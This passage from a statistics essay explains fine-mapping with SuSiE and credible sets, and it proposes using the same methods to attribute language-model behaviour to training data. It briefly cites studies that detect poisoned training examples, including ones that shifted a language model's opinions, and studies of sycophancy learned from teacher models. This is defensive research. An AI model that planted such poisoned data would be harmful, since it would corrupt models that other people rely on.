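The lasso, which Ilyas and colleagues used to fit datamodels, penalises the sum of the absolute effects. The penalty is the same whether an effect of 1 is assigned entirely to variable 1 or split between variables 1 and 2, so the choice depends on details of the software. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared effects, which is smaller for an even split ($0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$) than for a single effect ($1^2 + 0^2 = 1$). The elastic net therefore keeps both variables in each pair, which implies four real effects when there are only two.

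P-values calculated after selection don't show whether the method picked the right variable. If it picked variable 2, the p-value will be tiny, because variable 2 predicts the trait exactly as well as variable 1 does. The p-value reflects how precisely the method estimated the chosen variable's effect, but not the uncertainty about which variable to choose.

False discovery control limits the expected share of selected variables that have no effect. In this example, each variable has a 50% chance of being the one in its pair with no effect. A procedure that allows only 10% false discoveries therefore can't select any of them, even though the evidence for two real effects is overwhelming.

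A Bayesian analysis comes closer by giving every combination of variables a prior probability and updating it using the data. Here the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} each have a posterior probability of about 0.25. A variable's posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the total probability of the combinations that include it, which is about 0.5 for each of the four variables.

These PIPs are correct, but they don't show which combinations of variables are likely. Suppose instead that the only possible combinations were {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each with a probability of 0.5. Every PIP would still be 0.5, but the probability that at least one of variables 1 and 2 had an effect would be 0.5, compared with nearly 1 in the original example.

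The strongest conclusion the data support is that variable 1 or 2 has an effect, and variable 3 or 4 has an effect. Reporting the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} shows that there are at least two separate effects and which variables could be responsible for each.

### The definition of a credible set

Wang and colleagues define a credible set of level $\rho$ as a set of variables that has a probability of at least $\rho$ of containing at least one variable with a non-zero effect:

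$$\Pr(b_j \neq 0 \text{ for some } j \in C) \ge \rho.$$

The usual level is 95%. Any set that contains a credible set also meets the definition, so a further aim is to report as many sets as the data support, each with as few variables as possible.

Some earlier researchers used the same term for a set that contains every variable with an effect. In the four-variable example, such a set would have to be {1, 2, 3, 4}, which doesn't show whether there are two effects or four.

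It is also much harder to justify claiming that every cause has been found. If an analysis leaves out 1,000 variables, each with an independent 0.1% chance of having an effect, the probability that none of them has an effect is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A finite study can't rule out a tiny effect for any variable, so without strong assumptions about how few effects there are, only the set of all variables is certain to contain every cause.

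Researchers could also group similar variables before the analysis and then test each group. This would work for two pairs of identical variables, but real correlations rarely form such neat groups. If a researcher has grouped variables 2 and 3, the analysis can never narrow the effect down to variable 1 or 2 without also including variable 3.

Wang and colleagues compared their credible sets with a method of this kind, which tests groups in a hierarchy. In simulations with five real effects, the median size was 54 variables for the hierarchical method's groups and seven for the credible sets.

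### Finding one effect

Wang and colleagues introduced a method called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects". It builds on single-effect regression, a much simpler model that assumes exactly one variable has an effect.

Under this assumption, the calculation needs only a separate regression for each variable. Each regression gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect of that variable with how well they fit no effect at all. If $\pi_j$ is the prior probability that variable $j$ is the one with the effect, its posterior probability is

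$$\alpha_j = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathrm{BF}_j}{\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{BF}_k}.$$

To form a 95% credible set, the program sorts the variables by this probability and adds them one at a time until the total reaches 95%. Suppose four variables have equal priors and Bayes factors of 50, 50, 5 and 1, which add up to 106.

| Variable | Bayes factor | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
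| B | 50 | 0.472 | 0.943 |
| C | 5 | 0.047 | 0.991 |
| D | 1 | 0.009 | 1.000 |

A and B have a combined probability of only 94.3%, so the 95% set also includes C, although C has less than a 5% chance of being the cause. A 90% set would contain only A and B.

More data will shrink the set only if the variables differ. The z-score $z$, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, measures the strength of a variable's association. When a real cause has a strong association, its log Bayes factor exceeds that of a neighbour with correlation $r$ by roughly $(1-r^2)z^2/2$ on average. With a z-score of 6 and a correlation of 0.99, the odds favour the real cause by only 1.4 to 1. A study with 11 times as many people would raise the z-score to about 20 and the odds to about 50 to 1. If A and B are identical, the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 in a study of any size.

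Outside information can separate identical variables because it changes the priors. If biologists had reason to think A three times as likely as each of the others, the probabilities of A and B would become 0.73 and 0.24. Together they would reach 97%, so C would drop out of the set.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, examined five variants near the gene FTO that are associated with body mass index and almost perfectly correlated with one another. Laboratory studies had already identified one of them as causal. A method that used only the genetic associations ranked a different variant first. Wu and colleagues' method ranked the known causal variant first, with a probability of 0.47, probably because their priors took into account that this stretch of DNA has changed little during evolution.

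Another way to separate correlated variants is to combine data from people of different ancestries, because two variants that nearly always occur together in one population may often occur separately in another. *Improved multiancestry fine-mapping identifies cis-regulatory variants underlying molecular traits and disease risk* presents an extension of SuSiE that does this.

### Adding several effects together

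A region of DNA may contain several real effects, so SuSiE adds up $L$ single effects:

$$y = X\sum_{l=1}^{L} b_l + e.$$

Here $X$ holds everyone's variants, with one row per person and one column per variant. Each $b_l$ is a list of effects with exactly one non-zero entry. Researchers set $L$ to the largest number of effects they want to allow, often 10.

If all but one of the single effects were known, finding the last one would be easy. The program could subtract the known effects from the trait and run a single-effect regression on what was left. The fitting algorithm, iterative Bayesian stepwise selection, uses this idea even though no effect is known at the start:

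1. Set all $L$ effects to zero.
2. For each effect in turn, subtract the current estimates of all the others from the trait.
3. Run a single-effect regression on the remainder, and store the resulting probabilities and average effect sizes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the four-variable example, suppose variable 1 has an effect of 1 and variable 4 has an effect of 0.5. The first regression gives variables 1 and 2 a probability of about 0.5 each, so the program estimates an average effect of about 0.5 for each. Because the two variables are identical, subtracting half the effect through each one removes all of it. The second regression then finds variables 3 and 4, again with probabilities of about 0.5 each. The two single effects give the two credible sets directly.

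Stepwise selection would have picked variable 1 or 2 at random in the first step and then ignored the other. SuSiE keeps both, and it also revisits earlier choices. In one simulated dataset with 1,000 variants and two real effects, the variant with the strongest association had no effect. The first round produced a credible set that contained this variant and neither of the real causes. After ten rounds, SuSiE had produced two sets, one with three variants and one with 37, and each contained a real cause. The misleading variant was in neither set, because the other variants accounted for its association.

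The set of 37 shows why a list of top-scoring variants can be a poor summary. Each variant in it had a small PIP, so a researcher looking for PIPs above 0.9 would have found none there, even though there was strong evidence that at least one of the 37 had an effect.

SuSiE is fast because it never examines combinations of variants. An older program, CAVIAR, tries all combinations up to a chosen size, and there are 166 million ways to choose three variants from 1,000. On simulated datasets with three real effects, CAVIAR took an average of 48 minutes and SuSiE took 0.64 seconds. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) adapts SuSiE to work without individual people's data, using only each variant's z-score and the correlations between variants.

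The speed comes from an approximation that treats the $L$ single effects as independent given the data. No step of the algorithm makes this approximation worse, but the algorithm can still stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues show this with a series of measurements whose average shifts and then quickly shifts back. Including only one shift makes the fit worse, so the algorithm included neither and reported no credible sets. When started from the correct answer, it kept both shifts and fitted the data much better. Updating one effect at a time can therefore miss causes that improve the fit only when included together.

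### Purity

Researchers usually don't know how many real effects there are, so they set $L$ higher than they expect to need. The extra single effects then have no signal left to fit. If 1,000 variables all have the same Bayes factor for one of these effects, each gets a probability of 0.001, and a 95% credible set has to contain 950 of them, which barely narrows down where an effect might be.

SuSiE discards these sets using a minimum purity, usually 0.5. A set's purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two variables in it. The threshold is arbitrary, but in the simulations of Wang and colleagues most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05, so moving it would have changed little.

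Purity measures how similar the candidates in a set are to one another, so a pure set can still be wrong. If no variable has any effect, for example, every set the method reports is false, however closely its members are correlated. The stated 95% is the probability that the set contains a cause if the model's assumptions are right.

"Causal" has a limited meaning here too. As Li and Zhou explain, fine-mapping identifies variants likely to account for an association under a statistical model. Confounders the study hasn't fully controlled for can still affect the result. Showing that a variant takes part in a biological process requires experiments.

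### Variables outside every set

A variable outside every credible set may still have an effect. Wang and colleagues compare this to a non-significant p-value, which doesn't prove that an effect is zero. Their simulations show how often credible sets miss real effects. They used real DNA data with 1,000 variants per dataset and assigned effects to between one and five randomly chosen variants.

| Real effects per dataset | 95% sets that contain a real effect | Real effects that are in a set | Median set size |
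|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6 |
| 4 | 92% | 45% | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 7 |

With five effects, 90% of the sets contained a real effect, but nearly two thirds of the real effects weren't in any set. The total variation explained covered the same range however many effects there were, so adding effects made each one weaker on average. The sets became only slightly less reliable but captured far fewer of the real effects.

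The same limit applies to counting effects. Wang and colleagues used SuSiE to look for variants that affect how cells splice the RNA copied from genes, using 77,345 measurements from 87 people. They found 2,652 credible sets, of which 457 contained a single variant. Of the 2,496 measurements with at least one credible set, 2,357 had exactly one. A study of 87 people can detect only strong effects, so this doesn't show that a single variant controls each of those 2,357 measurements. Wang and colleagues expected larger studies to find more secondary effects.

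### Very many small effects

SuSiE assumes that only a few variables have effects, but many traits are polygenic, meaning that very many variants affect them, most only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that the fitting algorithm performed poorly in tests with 200 real effects among 1,000 variables.

*Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* (Cui, Elzur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether SuSiE's probabilities are reliable for real traits. If they are, about 95% of variants with a PIP of 0.95 should have an effect. Nobody can check this directly because the true causes of real traits are mostly unknown, so Cui and colleagues checked whether the results held up when they added more people.

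They took data on ten traits, including height and cholesterol, from about 366,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They ran SuSiE on a random 100,000 of these people and again on all of them. The replication failure rate is the share of variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the smaller sample whose PIP fell below 0.1 in the full one:

$$\text{RFR} = \Pr(\text{PIP}_{366{,}000} < 0.1 \mid \text{PIP}_{100{,}000} > 0.9).$$

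The replication failure rate was 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP, another widely used method. The PIPs implied that only about 2% of these variants would be false discoveries. In simulated data that matched the methods' assumptions, the failure rate was close to what the PIPs implied, so the test didn't cause the gap.

The variants that failed to replicate could still have been real if the larger analysis was wrong. To check, Cui and colleagues looked at where the variants were in the genome. Those that failed to replicate were less likely than those that replicated to lie in DNA with a known function, such as the parts that encode proteins, which suggests that many were false discoveries. They were still more likely to lie in such DNA than variants in general, so some were probably real.

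The test can also miss errors, because the full sample includes the smaller one and a variant wrongly ranked high in both samples counts as a success. The replication failure rate is therefore roughly a lower bound on the share of false discoveries, if the full sample is large enough to detect the real effects.

Cui and colleagues then looked for the cause by simulating missing variants, errors in the genetic data, unusual distributions of effect sizes, differences in ancestry, and large numbers of small effects. With the procedure they had used for the real traits, only the small effects made the PIPs unreliable. When small effects accounted for 75% of the genetic variation in the trait, only about 80% of the variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 had any effect, compared with the 97% that the PIPs implied.

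### How small effects produce false sets

Small effects cause false discoveries because a variant with no effect can be correlated with many variants that do have effects. *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, a tutorial from the Stephens Lab, the group behind SuSiE, works through a simulation of 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, 23 of which have effects. Standard SuSiE reports five credible sets, four of them false.

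One false set centres on variant 2716, which has no effect but has a z-score of 3.89. The table lists the largest contributions to variant 2716's association. Each contribution is another variant's effect multiplied by that variant's correlation with variant 2716.

| Variant with an effect | Effect | Correlation with 2716 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2714 | −0.27 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 2903 | 0.04 | 0.80 | +0.03 |
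| 2939 | −0.17 | −0.16 | +0.03 |
| 2943 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| 3410 | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 3565 | −0.18 | 0.19 | −0.03 |

No single variant explains the association, but the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. SuSiE is designed to find a few clear effects, so it represents the total as one effect at variant 2716.

Raising the minimum purity from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't solve this, because it leaves three sets, at least two of which are false. The false sets pass the stricter filter because their members are closely correlated with one another, and those members all share the same misleading signal.

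A strong cause can also show almost no association. Variant 2714 has the largest effect, but its z-score is only −0.41 because the effects of correlated variants almost exactly cancel its own. Screening out weakly associated variants before fine-mapping would have removed variant 2714.

### Adding a background of small effects

Cui and colleagues changed the model to allow for both kinds of effect. Their method, SuSiE-inf, assumes that

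$$y = X(\beta + \alpha) + e, \qquad \alpha_j \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

In this formula, $\beta$ contains a few large effects, as in standard SuSiE, and $\alpha$ gives every variant a small effect drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. The program estimates $\tau^2$, which describes the typical size of these small effects, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, but it doesn't estimate each small effect individually.

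The background changes what counts as surprising. Averaged over the possible small effects, the part of the trait that $\beta$ doesn't explain has the covariance matrix

$$\tau^2 XX^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ measures how similar each pair of people's DNA is in the region. Under the model, people with similar DNA therefore tend to have somewhat similar trait values even without large effects. A pattern that many small effects could easily produce is now weaker evidence for a large effect.

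Because every variant in the model has some effect, fine-mapping now aims to find the variants whose effects stand out from the background. A variant with a low PIP may still contribute to the trait through $\alpha$.

SuSiE-inf gave more reliable PIPs than SuSiE in simulations with many small effects and had a lower replication failure rate on the ten real traits, but it found slightly fewer of the real causes. In the tutorial's example, SuSiE-inf reports only one credible set. That set contains variant 2714, the strongest cause, which standard SuSiE missed, but SuSiE-inf misses the one real effect that standard SuSiE found.

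*SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compromise called SuSiE-ash. A single normal distribution poorly describes a background in which most variants do nothing and a few have moderate effects, so SuSiE-ash uses adaptive shrinkage to learn the distribution of background effects from the data. In tests with strong effects on a complex background, it reduced the false discovery rate by a factor of 1.5 to 3 without finding fewer real effects. The new software also runs up to five times as fast when it uses only summary data.

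| Method | Credible sets in the tutorial's example | Sets with a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| SuSiE | 5 | 1 |
| SuSiE-inf | 1 | 1 |
| SuSiE-ash | 3 | 3 |

SuSiE-ash gives the best result here, but it misses variant 2714, and its three sets cover only a few of the 23 real effects. A better model of the background prevents false sets, but small effects are still too small to detect.

### How much of a polygenic trait credible sets explain

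Wu and colleagues measured how well fine-mapping works on real polygenic traits. They analysed 13 million variants across the genome at once. Their model sorts effects into several size classes and learns from the data which kinds of DNA are most likely to affect a trait. They applied it to 48 traits, mostly from the UK Biobank, with an average sample of 291,000 people.

They found 19,863 credible sets with a median size of five variants. By their estimate, these sets captured only 0.9% of the causal variants, but they explained 17.7% of the SNP-based heritability, which is the variation in a trait that all the measured variants together account for. On average, each captured variant therefore explained about 24 times as much heritability as each missing one.

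These traits have some clear individual causes, but most of the heritability comes from variants that nobody can yet identify. The share of heritability traced to identified causes differs between traits. For schizophrenia, 13 individual variants and 156 credible sets together explained only 3.9% of the heritability, even with data from more than 130,000 people.

Wu and colleagues used the estimated distribution of effect sizes to predict how much larger studies would help. With 2 million people, credible sets should explain 57.9% of the heritability on average but capture only 10.4% of the causal variants. Explaining half of the heritability would take about 1 million people for blood cell traits and 4 million for cognitive traits. Explaining 80% would take about 3 million and 8 million, respectively.

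These predictions assume that the model has correctly estimated the distribution of effects, including effects too small to identify. A check on height is encouraging. The model predicted that a study of 5 million people would find about 10,000 individual variants, or 30,000 effects counting credible sets, and explain up to 95% of the heritability. An earlier association study of about that size had found 12,111 independent signals that explained nearly all of the heritability.

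Wu and colleagues also offer a global credible set, which aims to contain a chosen share of all the causal variants, a more realistic goal than containing every one. The program ranks variants by PIP and adds them until the PIPs sum to that share of the estimated number of causes. To capture 10% of the causes, the set had to include about 1.5% of all variants, and these explained 44.7% of the heritability. With 13 million variants, that is nearly 200,000, too many to test one by one.

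### Heritability shares

When effects are too small or too similar to separate, researchers can still ask how much a group of variants contributes. A group's heritability share is the part of the SNP-based heritability that its variants explain together. The group might be all the variants on a chromosome, in protein-coding DNA, or with effects of a certain size.

Perfect correlation within a group does no harm. If $x_1 = x_2$ and both have a variance of 1, the variance they explain is

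$$\operatorname{Var}(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2) = (b_1 + b_2)^2,$$

which depends only on the sum that the data can determine. Researchers don't need to know how the effect divides between the two variants.

Small effects are also easier to measure together. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated variants each explain 0.02% of the variation in a trait, so together they explain 20%. In a study of 10,000 people, the typical z-score of each variant would be about $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0002} = 1.4$. The usual threshold in a genome-wide study is about 5.5, so hardly any would reach it.

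Without any effects, each squared z-score would average 1, and the total for the group would be about 1,000, give or take 45. With these effects, each averages $1 + 2 = 3$, and the total is about 3,000. Dividing the excess of 2,000 by the 10,000 people gives the correct share of 20%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Researchers can therefore measure the group's total accurately while having almost no idea which members contribute most.

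SuSiE-inf uses the same principle when it estimates $\tau^2$ from all the variants in a region. Wang and colleagues didn't expect SuSiE itself to improve heritability estimates, because the best methods for that purpose allow many or all variants to have effects. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to identify particular causes or measure a total effect.

Correlation between groups remains a problem. If one of two identical variants is in group A and the other is in group B, no amount of data can determine which group should get the credit. With less extreme correlations, the variances don't add up neatly. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' contributions to the trait,

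$$\operatorname{Var}(g_A + g_B) = \operatorname{Var}(g_A) + \operatorname{Var}(g_B) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(g_A, g_B).$$

Suppose each of two groups alone explains 10% of the variation and their contributions have a correlation of 0.5. Together they explain 30%, and the extra 10 percentage points belong to neither group alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping closely correlated variants in the same group.

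A heritability share also describes differences between the people in a study, not the effect of removing the variants. A variant that everyone carries explains none of the variation in height, even if people would be much shorter without it.

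## Can credible sets be built for training examples?

Ilyas and colleagues train models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression to them, called a datamodel. This has the same form as a genetic association study, with each training run corresponding to a person and each training example to a genetic variant that some people carry and others don't.

| Genetic study | Study of training data |
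|---|---|
| Person | Training run |
| Variant the person carries | Example or group of examples the run includes |
| Trait, such as height | Trait score of the trained model |
| Effect of a variant | Average change in the trait score from including the example or group |
| Differences the variants don't explain | Differences between runs on the same data |

A researcher could therefore get credible sets of training examples by replacing the lasso in a datamodel with SuSiE, though nobody appears to have published such sets.

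The closest precedent is *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They also train on random subsets and fit a lasso, but they limit false discoveries by adding a knockoff for each real example, which is a column of random inclusions that had no effect on the training run. The knockoffs' coefficients show how large a coefficient can get by chance, and the researchers select only examples that clearly exceed this level. In one test, they hid 20 poisoned images among about 50,000 and trained roughly 2,500 classifiers. On average, 95% of the images they selected were poisoned, and they found 59% of the poisoned ones. However, their method selects individual examples and assumes that few training examples have an effect.

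### Identical texts under random inclusion

People inherit correlated genetic variants together, but researchers can choose which training examples each run includes. If they flip a separate coin for each example in each run, the inclusion of one example is uncorrelated with the inclusion of another except by chance, even when the two texts are identical. With 100 runs, this chance correlation is typically about 0.1.

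Random inclusion lets us measure the effect of each copy, and it can show that more than one copy raises the trait score. Suppose a model's trait score is 10% without copies A and B, and 20% with either or both. A adds 10 points when B is absent and nothing when B is present, so its average effect is 5 points. The same is true of B. Both copies are causes, so with enough runs SuSiE would correctly give each a posterior inclusion probability near 1 and report two credible sets, {A} and {B}.

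A genetic credible set is useful because some of its variants may only be correlated with a causal variant and have no effect themselves. But identical training texts have identical effects, so if one copy is a cause, the other is too.

SuSiE's purity filter causes another problem for larger families. Suppose each of 100 paraphrases has an effect too small to detect alone. A set containing all 100 would be useful, but SuSiE would discard it because random inclusion leaves their columns uncorrelated, so the set's purity would be close to zero. The filter works in genetics because variants that could explain the same signal have similar columns.

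The inclusion rate also matters when examples are redundant. In an experiment with poisoned images, Lin and colleagues found that removing up to half of the training data at random didn't affect the model's mistake. They therefore vary the inclusion rate, so that some runs contain few enough poisoned images for one more to matter. If the rate is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an example's average effect equals its Shapley value.

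In the earlier model with 100 copies, lowering the inclusion rate from 50% to 10% raises the effect of each copy from 0.0028 to 0.025. The larger effect is easier to detect, but it is the effect of adding a copy to a small dataset. A developer still needs a separate test to find out what removing the copy from the full dataset would do.

### Where bystanders exist

Correlated columns return when researchers can't include examples independently, as when a company analyses models it has already trained. If every run that used conversations from one forum also used those from another, either forum may have had no effect on the trait, so a credible set containing both would be correct.

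Responses from the same generating model are also often added to the training data together. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with DPO, each on chosen and rejected responses written by a different pair of teacher models. The teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Researchers can use an experiment like this to measure the effect of the choice of teachers, but not of any single response.

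The best match for genetic variants is probably attributes, which are properties that many examples share, such as opening with praise or being long. Suppose researchers include or leave out whole sources at random in each training run, and record the share of training replies that open with praise and the average reply length. If sources with more praise also have longer replies, the two measurements will be correlated across runs. Praise might increase sycophancy while length has no effect, or the reverse. The credible set {praise, length} would express this uncertainty, which researchers could then resolve by rewriting the replies to remove the praise but keep their length, and training again. Nobody appears to have combined fine-mapping and rewriting in this way.

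Such a study can also use families of near-duplicates as units if each family has one column and its members are always included together. The analysis then tests which families matter, without having to choose between copies. Researchers have to decide in advance which texts belong to the same family, and a mistake can hide a cause or split it across two families.

Lin and colleagues work at two levels of detail. For each training run, they randomly select whole sources, then randomly select members of those sources. They use the same runs to identify first which sources matter and then which members do. They tested this on a million Amazon reviews by 300,000 users, divided into 300 groups by date, with poisoned reviews in two of the groups. After 1,500 training runs, they had found about 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false discoveries, while their method without the grouping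 had found none.

### How many training runs it takes

Suppose that the trait score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that a random half of $R$ runs include a given group of examples. The estimated effect is the difference between the average scores of the two halves. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/(R/2)$, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

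The table shows how many runs are needed for an effect to be five times its standard error, assuming $\sigma$ is 1 percentage point. The last column is based on the Olmo 3 DPO stage, which takes 225 GPU-hours on the full data and about half that on half the data.

| Effect of the group | Runs needed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 25 | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 100 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 points | 400 | 45,000 |
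| 0.1 points | 10,000 | 1.1 million |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take almost five times as much compute as pretraining the model.

When a trait is additive, the effect of a single example is too small to detect in practice. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 examples adds 0.002 points, so detecting the effect of one would take 25 million runs. If researchers divide the same data into 20 random groups of 500, each group adds 1 point and 100 runs are enough. All 20 groups would have about the same effect, which would be evidence that no single group causes most of the trait.

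An effect of five standard errors is a sensible target even when the threshold for a discovery is lower. With 20 groups and a threshold of three standard errors, the chance of any false discovery is about 5%, and an effect of five standard errors passes 98% of the time. Testing 260,000 preference pairs individually at the same threshold would produce about 700 false discoveries. Raising the threshold to five would prevent nearly all of them, but an effect of exactly five standard errors would then pass only half the time.

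The same runs can be used to estimate every group's effect, because each run includes about half of the groups, and they can be used for any number of traits. However, the groups' effects add variation to the trait score. Twenty groups with effects of 1 point each add a standard deviation of 2.2 points, more than twice the assumed noise. Fitting all the groups in one regression removes this variation, but only if there are clearly more runs than groups. Twenty-five runs are therefore enough for a few groups with effects of 2 points, but not for 50 sources.

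### Measuring the noise

The assumed standard deviation of 1 point includes both the randomness of training and errors in scoring the responses. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the randomness of training. They trained models several times on each of many random subsets and divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance of the expected results across subsets.

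| Model and task | Noise variance divided by signal variance |
|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 |
| BERT, judging whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 |

For the image classifier, 77% of the variation between single runs on different subsets was noise. An attribution method that perfectly predicted the expected results would correlate at only 0.48 with single runs. The usual remedy is to train about five times on each subset and average the results. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct the correlation for it. The corrected correlation matched the usual score with two to five times fewer runs.

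A fine-mapping study could use the same idea by training on a new subset in most runs and repeating only enough subsets to estimate the noise. The ratios for the two language tasks are encouraging, but they apply to outputs on single test items. Averaging over many prompts would reduce noise specific to each prompt, but not noise that affects every prompt in a run, such as when one run happens to produce a more agreeable model.

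The choice of measurement matters too. Ilyas and colleagues recorded how far the correct class's score exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong class, because recording only whether the classifier was right would have lost information about its confidence. For sycophancy, the log-probability difference between an honest and a sycophantic reply likewise keeps information about the model's confidence that a flip rate loses.

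Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, make noise part of the definition of influence. They ask how easily someone could tell from a trained model's results whether its training data had included a given set. If the results with and without the set are normally distributed with the same spread, the answer depends only on

$$\mu = \frac{\text{effect of the set}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 point, a set that changes the trait score by 2 points has a $\mu$ of 2. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect from a single run that the set was left out 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.1 points, it would do so only 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

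Measuring $\mu$ directly takes hundreds of runs. Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run by comparing the gradients of training batches that contain the set with those of batches that don't. They used this method to find poisoned examples that changed the opinions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Experiments on single examples confirm that the noise problem is serious. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat a trained model as a random draw from the models that the same data could have produced. They trained small image classifiers with and without each example, using ten random seeds and saving five checkpoints per seed. The table shows the average p-value for the effect of one training image on one test image.

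| Training data | Initial parameters vary | Only the order of the data varies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | 0.33 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The last column is closer to fine-tuning, which normally starts from a fixed checkpoint. But larger models were noisier. When only the data order varied, the average p-value on the handwritten digits rose to 0.79 for a fine-tuned vision transformer. A few pairs of training and test images still had effects that clearly exceeded the noise.

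These results probably understate the problem for language models. Each of the 150 training images is a much larger share of the data than one preference pair among 260,000. The statistical test was also lenient. It compared 50 checkpoints trained with an example to 50 trained without it, and treated all 2,500 pairings as independent.

### Letting the data choose the size of the group

Researchers rarely know in advance whether they will be able to identify a single example, a family or only a whole source. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, introduced a method called BLiP that makes this choice from the data. It starts with the posterior distribution from any Bayesian analysis and a list of candidate groups, which may overlap. For each candidate group $G$, the posterior gives the probability $p_G$ that at least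 one member has an effect. BLiP then selects groups that don't overlap, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{G \text{ selected}} \frac{p_G}{|G|},$$

while keeping the expected share of false groups below a chosen limit. Dividing by the size of the group, $|G|$, rewards precise answers.

Suppose examples A and B have inclusion probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the probability that at least one of them has an effect is 0.98. A third example, C, has an inclusion probability of 0.97, and the limit on false discoveries is 5%.

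| Selection | Value | Expected share of false groups |
|---|---|---|
| {C} | 0.97 | 3% |
| {A} and {C} | 1.57 | 21.5% |
| {A, B} and {C} | 1.46 | 2.5% |

Selecting {A} and {C} has the highest value but exceeds the limit, so BLiP selects {A, B} and {C}. It reports A and B as a group because the evidence isn't strong enough to report A alone.

BLiP has no purity filter, so it could report a family of paraphrases even when their columns are uncorrelated, but only if the posterior supported an effect somewhere in the family. Suppose each of 100 paraphrases has an estimated effect of half a standard error. If the estimates are independent, their sum is five of its own standard errors from zero. But under a prior in which effects are rare and unrelated, the posterior could still favor no effect for every paraphrase. The model would need a prior in which members of a family tend to have similar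 effects. Nobody appears to have built such a model for training data or applied BLiP to training data.

Researchers can also make the experiment more efficient by including or leaving out all 100 paraphrases together. With the same number of runs, the family's effect is then 50 standard errors, compared with five when each paraphrase is included separately. Reaching five standard errors would take only a hundredth as many runs. This calculation assumes that the paraphrases' effects add up. When the paraphrases are redundant, testing them together helps even more, because leaving them all out reveals an effect that separate inclusion mostly hides.

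Spector and Janson applied BLiP to existing analyses of genetic and astronomical data, and it increased the precision-weighted number of discoveries by 30–120%. BLiP's limit on false discoveries is reliable only if the posterior is correct, and SuSiE's posterior can be badly wrong when a trait has many small effects. The rule against overlapping groups is also awkward for attributes. If a reply comes from a sycophantic teacher and opens with praise, BLiP can report the group of replies from that teacher or the group that opens with praise, but not both. It fits nested groups better, such as families within sources.

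### Fine-mapping influence scores

A researcher could try to avoid retraining altogether by using influence scores as the z-scores in the version of SuSiE that Zou and colleagues developed for summary data, with similarities between training gradients as the correlations. This proposal is also untested, and it depends on an assumption about noise that has no support.

Let the columns of $G$ be the gradients of the training examples, and let $q$ be the query gradient with its sign reversed. The influence scores are then $s = G^\top H^{-1} q$. Suppose that $q$ is a combination of a few training gradients plus a remainder, so $q = Gb + e$. Substituting this gives

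$$s = Kb + G^\top H^{-1}e, \qquad K = G^\top H^{-1}G.$$

After putting the variants and the trait on a common scale, SuSiE for summary data assumes that

$$z \sim N(\sqrt{n}\,Rb,\; R),$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $R$ contains the correlations between variants. The first terms match, because $K$ measures similarity between training examples just as $R$ does between variants. But SuSiE also assumes that the errors in the z-scores have the covariance $R$.

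This assumption makes sense in genetics because the z-scores all come from the same people. If some people are tall for reasons unrelated to the variants in the study, they affect the z-score of every variant they carry, so correlated variants have correlated errors. Influence scores from one model have no comparable sample, and their errors come from approximating the curvature, choosing the prompts and analysing one training run. These errors would have covariance $K$ if the remainder $e$ had covariance $H$. That would require $e$ to vary most in the directions where the training loss curves most sharply, and there is no evidence that it does.

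Influence scores also have no natural scale. A z-score of 3 means an estimate is three standard errors from zero, but a researcher can double every influence score without changing the information about the examples. If two examples had scores of 3 and 2, SuSiE would favour the first by odds of roughly 12 to 1. Doubling both scores would raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1. The stated probability of a credible set would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

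Researchers could investigate the noise by retraining a model several times, calculating influence scores for each version and checking whether the scores vary together as $K$ predicts. This would also provide standard errors, but it wouldn't reveal errors that every version shares. In a test on handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that average influence scores didn't correlate with the average effects of removing examples.

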